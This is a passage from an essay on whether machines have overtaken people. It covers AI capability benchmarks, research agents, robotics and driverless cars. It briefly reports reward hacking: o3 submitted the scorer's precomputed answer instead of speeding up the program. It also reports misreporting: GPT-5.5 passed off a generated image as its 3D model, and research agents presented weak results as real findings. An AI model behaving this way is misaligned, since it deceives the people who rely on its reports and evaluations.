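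The projection also assumes that succeeding half the time is good enough. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than for 50%, though it grew at nearly the same rate. Reaching a month at 80% would take another two or more doublings, or eight to ten months if the horizon doubles every four months. Few employers would accept a worker who failed at one month-long project in five, and METR has too few tasks to measure the horizon at success rates much above 80%.

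Finally, the calculation assumes that no ceiling is near. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and tiny changes in the early data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. Butler's author was also unable to estimate a ceiling from early progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also measures growth with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both from all the scores together. It can then compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

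GPT-4 scored 125.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Epoch's data up to September 2026 show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so growth sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A gain of 14 or 15 points a year would then be about three doublings, or one every four months. This agrees with METR's result but doesn't independently confirm it, since the rule comes from comparing the two measures on the same models.

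Like IQ, the index has no natural zero, so Astra's score being a third higher than GPT-4's does not mean it is a third more able. The index can show whether machine progress is speeding up or slowing down. But it doesn't show where an average adult or an expert would fall on the scale, so it can't supply the human starting lead used in the catch-up formula.

Some evidence points to a further acceleration at Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal data and found that Anthropic's own version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of this to AI's help with the research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the case depends on counting unreleased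 models. Looking only at public models, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

### Short of long tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the other times are estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, therefore doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, though she still thinks her January forecasts were much too cautious.

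Models also cheat. In 2025 METR reported that o3, an OpenAI model, was asked to speed up a program but instead found and submitted the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one group of long tasks. METR now searches for such cases and has people review them, but any cheating they miss makes the measured horizon too long.

How long a task takes a person depends heavily on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues compared times for some real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take an insider about one to three hours.

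### Real work is messier

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers. A computer must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. None involves dealing with other agents, and few carry a penalty for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

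This objection is strong against reading the horizon as a measure of what AI can do at work, but weaker against using it to measure growth. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found roughly exponential growth in other fields, with very different horizons, though it cautions that much of the data, including those for self-driving and computer use, are less robust. But even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly models are improving at work that can't be scored that way.

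Companies have begun to publish figures from their own research, which is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

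Agents look much less capable when they must succeed reliably. Naam calculates from company data that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicted. These estimates depend on how the companies judge success and how long they think a human would take, and researchers may give better agents harder tasks of the same length. Still, the estimates suggest that agents are improving much faster at occasionally completing long tasks than at reliably completing short ones.

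### What could slow the growth?

Much of the growth has come from using more computing power. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch concluded that the computation used to train the largest models could probably keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when a training run might use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. The tightest limits they found were electricity and the supply of chips. By then a single site might draw between one and five gigawatts, roughly the output of one to five large nuclear reactors.

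Money sets a limit that is easier to calculate. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $80 billion in five years, and in less than twelve it would exceed the annual output of the United States. Spending must therefore slow long before then. Machine ability could keep growing through better methods and cheaper chips, but without rapidly rising spending, which has been one of the main sources of its growth.

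Developers are also running short of human writing to train on. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. Companies have since relied more on reinforcement learning, which needs no new human text. A model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning will be a much less efficient way to improve models than learning from text. A model learning from text gets feedback on every word it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of words and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. In a 2025 essay, Ord estimated that this cuts the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In another, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he concluded from OpenAI's published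 charts that it took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think for 100 times as long.

Companies could afford such increases at first because they had spent so little on reinforcement learning. Once it makes up a large share of the training bill, spending ten times as much on it multiplies nearly the whole bill by ten. Letting models think for longer still helps, but it raises the cost of each use. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

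Epoch's researchers agree with part of this. Josh You wrote in 2025 that the computing power used for reinforcement learning had been growing tenfold every few months and would soon have to slow to the growth rate of computing power as a whole. But other work from Epoch found that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, and that the price of using a model of a given ability had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. If these trends continue, long thinking will soon become much cheaper. The index also showed no slowdown up to September 2026, although that can't refute a prediction about 2027.

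Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic also found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though METR said it was not confident of this. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR is confident that the company's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, a shortage of money would slow progress more than METR's account suggests.

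A slowdown should show up first in the index. At 14 points a year, the best score would reach about 181 in September 2027. A score below 174 would mean that growth had at least halved. One disappointing model would prove little, since other companies might release better ones within weeks. The evidence would be stronger if several companies fell behind the trend for a year while spending more on computing, and their success rates on their own long tasks stayed flat. Companies might also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged them to. Public scores would then level off even if the laboratories had better models internally, so identifying a technical limit would require the internal results too.

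## In which kinds of mental work do people still do better?

In *The Book of the Machines*, Butler's fictional author concedes that a machine is superhuman in its own sphere but "shows badly in a dilemma". An engine of 1872 did only one job, whereas a current AI model can attempt almost any academic question, so exam questions are no longer a good way to find out where it will struggle. Researchers have turned to testing models on complete pieces of work that require interpreting a brief, choosing an approach, noticing when something has gone wrong and deciding when the result is good enough.

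### Freelance jobs

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the website Upwork, had already completed. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours. An AI agent, a model with tools for acting on a computer, gets the same brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

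In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six projects, or 2.5% of the total. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. The failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The best rate rose sixfold in about eight months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, or about 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise may come from giving the agents more resources. The first agents had at most $30 of computing per project, whereas Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised its work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out.

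Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranking doesn't yet include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so 15.8% probably understates what agents can do now. It also has no score for a second freelancer attempting the same jobs, who would surely do worse than the first on some of them, so an agent could match professionals while scoring well below 100%.

AI agents have done best at audio editing, logos, report writing and interactive charts, and worst at tasks where they must look closely at what they have made. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it showed that model. The Center for AI Safety also tried out an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

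Results on other professional tasks look much better. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI, lists a score of 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting in its *APEX Benchmarks*. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that an agent could do the whole job. Epoch AI has tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

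### Using a computer for an hour or two

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, an expense claim, the agent must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, check the order against emails and bank records, and recover employee details from an old report. Halfway through, a new email changes what the agent should do, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

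Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which give a score *s* between 0 and 1. Two formulas summarise the scores over N tasks:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that completed 90% of every task would have a partial score of 90 but a full score of 0, because it finished none of them. An agent that finished 90% of the tasks and made no progress on the rest would score 90 on both. The full score is usually closer to what an employer wants, since someone still has to find and finish whatever the agent left undone.

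The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks, though it scored 54.8% with partial credit. It averaged about 43% of the marks on the tasks it failed to complete, so most of its failures were not near misses. The same model scored 83.5% on an improved edition of the first OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra, released after these tests, set a new standard for computer use. Comparing later scores on this benchmark takes care because *RSIAgent* (2026) uses only 82 of the tasks, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 but lets its agent type commands as well as click, which the main official tests usually do not allow.

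### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a harder kind of work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and access to the web, where it could not find the answer. The researchers who wrote the papers then marked the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

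They rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small datasets that they picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

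Two papers are a small sample. The markers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer, and no human newcomer was given the same six days for comparison. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. But the markers here were confident experts, and their scores of 1 or 2 out of 6 were too low for the papers to have been borderline.

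### Do errors accumulate?

One explanation for failure on long tasks is that small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing a 300-step task is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 74%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has used this calculation to argue that language models, which write one piece of a word at a time, tend to drift away from correct answers.

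Some evidence suggests that AI agents do worse on longer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the rate of full completion falls towards zero on the longest tasks, although partial scores stay high. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents succeed at freelance projects that take people a long time about as often as at quick ones. The type of work seems to matter more than its length. Current models can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

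The OSWorld scores don't fit the simple version either, in which an agent has the same independent chance of passing each checkpoint. If each task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that completed 20.6% of tasks would have to pass each checkpoint about 94% of the time, and its partial score would also be about 94%. The actual partial score was 54.8%. Agents must be failing many checkpoints together, as they would if they misunderstood a task or missed a fact that everything else depended on.

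They also spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. The Riemann proof was much longer than any of these tasks, but Lean could catch each mistake as it arose. Errors seem to accumulate mainly where nothing catches them, and people still do better partly because they check their own work.

### Learning from experience

A person in a new job improves over months. In ordinary use, an AI model's internal numbers stay fixed after training, so it can keep notes but doesn't otherwise improve with practice. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong.

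Two results support this explanation. GPT-5 scored almost zero for storing new long-term memories, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues drifted away from explicit instructions about page limits and how long to spend exploring. However, Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar video games, and it did far better with a harness that managed its records well. Notes may therefore replace much of the learning when someone can write down what the job requires, but they are less likely to help with a skill like playing the saxophone.

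### How much data does a learner need?

Meta trained its 2024 model, Llama 3, on more than 15 trillion word-pieces. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate that Alex Warstadt and colleagues used in 2023, so the model was trained on about a hundred thousand times as much language.

LeCun instead counts the data children take in through their eyes. He calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 10^15 bytes this way, around 50 times as much data as the largest language models had read. On this view, children learn efficiently because they learn about the physical world directly, and text leaves most of it out. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any visual data. Evolution may also have given children a head start that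 neither count includes.

Needing more data is less of a handicap for a machine than it would be for a person, because developers can train a machine once and then copy it as often as they like. The need for data matters most where few examples exist, as with a rare disease, a company's own product or a new research question.

### Judgement

A computer can check a proof, but finding out whether a question was worth asking may take years. This makes good judgement hard to reward in training, and may explain why agents choose poor experiments and stop too early. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe are the best evidence for it.

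The study also contains some evidence that part of the agents' problem may be acting on a judgement more than forming one. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. A reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right here, but the AI reviewers raised many of the specific objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing without changing course.

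### Local knowledge

Much useful knowledge is never written down. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 about knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which supplier is reliable this month. Even the whole internet doesn't explain why a particular company's accounts have two columns for tax, so an AI model trained on it lacks that information. Such gaps would help to explain why the best models fell short on Epoch's own work. People also work more slowly without local knowledge. METR's contractors took many times as long as its own staff to repair the organisation's software.

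Missing information can't explain most AI failures on the Remote Labor Index, because the brief and files come from the professional who did the job and contain enough to complete it. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents that lack a fact can ask a simulated user for it, but they often guess where a good new employee, who also knows very little, would ask.

### LeCun's and Marcus's case against language models

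LeCun argues that these weaknesses come from the way language models work, and that making the models larger will not remove them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a machine that would learn to predict, in outline, what will happen in the world, and then plan by comparing the likely consequences of different actions. He thinks a system that mainly predicts text has too poor a model of the world to do this reliably.

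The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different objection in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He trained a simple neural network to copy its input, using only even numbers written in binary, which always end in 0. The network failed on odd numbers, which end in 1. A person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus concluded that networks do well close to their training examples but can't be trusted far from them, and that machines need explicit symbols and rules as well.

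Sceptics have also named particular tasks that language models could not do. Machines have since managed many of them:

- In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023.
- In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Current models rarely make mistakes like this.
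- Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found that GPT-4 could solve only about a third of some simple block-stacking problems. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8%, though only about half when the researchers disguised the wording.
- In 2022 Marcus doubted that by 2029 AI would be able to turn any written proof into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now do this for some very long proofs, though nobody has shown that they can do it for all.

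Machines still cannot reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, another task on Marcus's 2022 list. But given his and LeCun's track records, we should doubt any claim that machines will never be able to do a particular task.

Their general argument is harder to refute because the systems have changed. Today's agents learn by trial and error, run programs and use proof checkers, and Marcus counts these additions as support for his view that networks need help from symbols. He may be right about what a network can do alone, but Butler's forecast would also come true if the machine that surpassed human intelligence combined a network with a proof checker.

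### Wang's claim

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. He wrote on 22 November 2026 (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026) that models are now intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field, but still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). By plumbing he means connecting a model to the tools and information it needs. He argued that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of it.

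Wang's argument assumes that anyone who can do the hardest intellectual work can also do the easier kinds. Claude had a specialist to guide it and a program to check its steps, while the agents that failed at AI research had neither. They were also older models, so their failure doesn't refute Wang. He is a senior author on the Remote Labor Index paper, which found agents near the bottom of the scale a year earlier. His claim also depends on what counts as know-how. If the word covers knowing which experiment to run and when to start again, it includes much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

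If Wang is right, models should catch up with people once they are given what they lack. An employer could test this by giving one of the newest models and a newly hired professional the same company documents, working tools and access to a colleague who answers questions. For several months, reviewers could mark the work without knowing which of them had done it. Wang should expect the model to catch up quickly, whereas LeCun and Marcus should expect it to stay behind on unfamiliar problems. Comparing the model's work in the first and last months would also show whether it was learning from the job.

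The freelance projects are a rough version of this test, since agents get the files and more than 30 professional programs. The best score of 15.8% counts against Wang, though he could reply that clumsiness with 3D software comes from how the agents are connected to it, not from a lack of intelligence. Research offers a cleaner test. Someone could repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with dozens of papers, the newest models, markers who don't know who wrote what, and human newcomers working to the same deadline. If the newcomers did well while the agents still chose tiny datasets and stopped early, the problem would be the agents' judgement rather than their connection to the software. If the agents won acceptance for answers to questions that no person had helped them approach, the sceptics would lose their best remaining example.

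## Have machines overtaken people in physical skill?

Machines had overtaken people in strength and speed before Butler made his forecast. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of useful power through an eight-hour day. The engines of the *Great Eastern*, the ship Butler mentioned in his 1863 letter, delivered roughly 6 million watts, as much as 80,000 labourers. Locomotives had already passed 60 miles an hour, more than twice the speed any sprinter has reached since.

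Those engines repeated one movement in conditions people had prepared, such as level rails. Much physical work also needs dexterity and the ability to move around unfamiliar places. A forklift is far stronger than a removal man, for example, but it can't carry a wardrobe down the stairs of an unfamiliar house.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has been improving the parts of the brain used for perception and movement for perhaps a billion years, whereas abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. As a result, people are much better at seeing and moving, which they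 do without noticing, than at reasoning, which takes them great effort.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, offers an explanation for why it seems surprising that physical skills are harder to automate than mathematics. We tend to call a skill easy when people differ little at it, and natural selection has made nearly everyone good at walking and grasping. Mathematics looks hard because mathematicians differ enormously in ability. Erdil predicted that AI would automate mathematical research and programming before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons, and so far he has been right.

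In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks will seem to confirm the paradox even if there is no such pattern overall. Narayanan also points out that recognising objects was a standard example of what computers could not do until neural networks became good at it around 2012.

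That is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict what robots will be unable to do in five years. But Butler's forecast concerns what people actually do, so it doesn't depend on whether the pattern holds for every conceivable task. People spend much of their lives on tasks like dressing a child or clearing a table.

### Drone racing

Robots have done best in sports with a fixed course or table. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that Swift, an autonomous drone, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. The pilots flew the same kind of drone through the same seven gates and had a week to practise on the track. Swift used only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. The researchers corrected a simulator with data from real flights, and Swift then learned to fly in it in less than an hour of computing.

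Swift also set the fastest time, but it could not recover from a crash as the human pilots sometimes did, and a change in lighting could cause errors. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions on a larger course in Abu Dhabi.

### Table tennis

In 2024 a robot from Google DeepMind beat every beginner it played at table tennis and lost to every advanced player. Sony's robot Ace improved on this quickly. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite amateurs but lost both against professionals, according to Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives its results against eight professionals between February and April 2026:

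| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | women's 5 | 100% | yes |
| Kihara | women's 13 | 100% | yes |
| Shiomi | women's 32 | 75%, then 100% in a second session | no |
| Nagao | women's 195 | 100% | no |
| Ryuzaki | men's 99 | 33% | yes |
| Okano | men's 179 | 100% | no |
| Igarashi | men's 211 | 50% | yes |
| Ono | men's 296 | 0% | no |

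Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and about 50th among men. Her estimate for the men's ranking seems generous, since Ace lost most of its matches against the highest-ranked man it faced and all of those against the lowest-ranked. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and Torrente, 2026) counts eight wins against nine professionals, perhaps because it treats Shiomi's two sessions as two opponents.

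The conditions favoured Ace in two ways. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) reports that Ace watches the ball through nine cameras around the court, whereas a player has two eyes on one side of the table. The professionals were also unfamiliar with Ace. Hirano said she usually reads an opponent's mood and expectations, but couldn't do so with Ace. Someone who had practised against the robot for a month might find a weakness, and the results don't show whether Ace would adapt.

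Ace is an arm that slides on a fixed frame, so it doesn't have to keep its balance. Humanoid robots have to balance, and they are further behind. In *HITTER* (2025), one returned 24 of 26 balls that the researchers threw to it and kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that another rallied with Ding in an exhibition at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, and that the humanoids there relied on ten cameras around the table.

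### The Beijing half-marathons

About twenty humanoid robots entered the first robot half-marathon in Beijing on 19 April 2025, and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. It fell once and needed three battery changes, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025). The rules let engineers steer a robot by remote control or have it follow a person, and most robots needed guidance the whole way.

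A year later more than 100 teams entered, and a robot built by the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, navigating on its own. The human record, held by Jacob Kiplimo, is 57:20, and the fastest man in the human race that day took 1:07:47, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). The robots' winning speed more than tripled in a year, while the human mile record took 86 years to get 14% faster.

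About 40% of the teams ran autonomously in 2026. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, so the fastest finish of the day, a remote-controlled robot's 48:19, counted as about 57:59. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that teams could help autonomous robots too, by lifting them off the road after a crash. The winner hit a barricade in the final sprint and fell, and staff had to get it going again.

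Machines have therefore run this distance faster than the best human runners, though with some help and on a closed road. But this is closer to what locomotives did than it looks, because the robot repeats one movement along a prepared route. The result is weak evidence of whether the same machine could cross a cluttered kitchen.

### Driverless cars

Driving takes little dexterity but a lot of perception, and other road users are unpredictable. The best evidence on self-driving cars comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its taxis carry passengers in several American cities without a human driver. The cars can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, but Waymo says the staff don't steer them.

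Crash counts for driverless cars and people are hard to compare because companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would never mention. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, leaves out duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then counts only the crashes its researchers judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22% met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving themselves, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. At the human crash rate, there would have been about 200 over the same distance.

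Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper from 2025, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Its authors, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, work for Waymo. The company's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and report 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer.

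The comparisons are fair only if the taxis and human drivers use similar roads, so Waymo leaves motorways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and its cities have hardly any snow. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%.

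The human figures include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody has good records of how far sober, attentive people drive, so the data cannot show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver. There is also too little data yet to compare death rates. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three deaths in 271 million miles. There is strong evidence that machines now drive more safely than the average person in these cities, in good weather and on streets that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

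### Handling objects

Robots are much less reliable with their hands. The best results come from developers testing their own systems, usually on a few chosen tasks. Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model for each of five skills, such as opening a drawer or picking up a napkin. The models succeeded 90% of the time in homes and with objects that were not in their training data, when another AI system checked each attempt and triggered a retry after a failure.

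In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot controlled by its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar houses, a more general skill. The company acknowledged that the robot could fail to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, and that it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

Results were less impressive in two independent tests, in which the testers, rather than the developers, chose the tasks. In 2025 a group at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an earlier Physical Intelligence model in its own laboratory and found that it succeeded at simple tasks between 20% and 50% of the time. Stanford University's BEHAVIOR challenge of the same year set 50 household chores in a simulated home and supplied 200 human demonstrations of each. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly completed chores.

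Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO, a household robot from the company 1X, in October 2025. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do, and the robot still took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person was already making the decisions, so better AI alone would not have fixed this. The robot's hands and senses, or the link between them and the operator, must have been part of the problem.

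Warehouses and factories are easier because engineers can choose the task and arrange everything around it. Amazon's researchers reported in 2025 that a robot had put more than 500,000 items onto crowded fabric shelves about as quickly and tightly as people do. The company was describing its own machine, but half a million items are much better evidence than a video. All these results date from 2025 or earlier, and as the half-marathons showed, a year can make a big difference. Even so, a robot in an unprepared home would have to do far more than the Amazon robot does. In 2025 Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot thought robots would take five more years to become really useful in homes, according to Caixin Global.

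### Why robots have improved more slowly

One reason machines lag in physical skill is that developers have much less data to train them on. People have written trillions of words and put them online, but almost nobody has recorded the forces in their fingers while buttoning a shirt. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its first general model on about 10,000 hours of robot movement, which is about five years of full-time work for one person. Video of people working is plentiful, but it doesn't show how hard they grip.

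Simulators can supply practice where the physics is simple, as with Swift. They are less accurate for cloth, food and other soft materials. Even for a bouncing ball, Sony's engineers had to correct their simulator with data from real matches, and they discarded some serves that worked in simulation but failed on the real table. Sony AI says Ace also had to play increasingly strong players to learn how they play, so its progress depends on professionals' schedules.

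Trial and error is slow in the physical world. A robot that attempts a one-minute task without a break makes 1,440 attempts a day, so a million attempts would take it nearly two years. Someone also has to reset the objects after each attempt. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero played millions of games of Go against itself within weeks. Developers can shorten the wait by using many robots at once, but they have to build, house and repair each one. Robots also wear out. When the company Figure ran humanoids at a BMW factory in 2025, the forearm, with its many small joints and cables, broke more often than any other part.

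Finally, physical mistakes are often more harmful and harder to undo. If a language model writes a bad paragraph, the user can delete it and ask for another. A robot that dropped 1% of the dishes it handled would lose about two a week in a household that handles 30 a day, and a robot strong enough to lift an old man out of bed could injure him. The self-driving car project that became Waymo began in 2009 but didn't offer driverless rides to the public until 2020. Its engineers spent most of that time on rare situations, because a car that drives well 99% of the time is still far too dangerous to use without a human driver.

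## Can machines now improve machines without people?

Butler's fictional author answered the objection that machines cannot reproduce by arguing that people help them do so, as bees help clover by pollinating it. An AI model needs hardly any such help, because anyone with the file and enough chips can copy it. But a copy is no better than the original, and for the forecast to come true, each generation of machines has to improve on the last. Until recently, people did nearly all the thinking behind those improvements.

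### Good's argument

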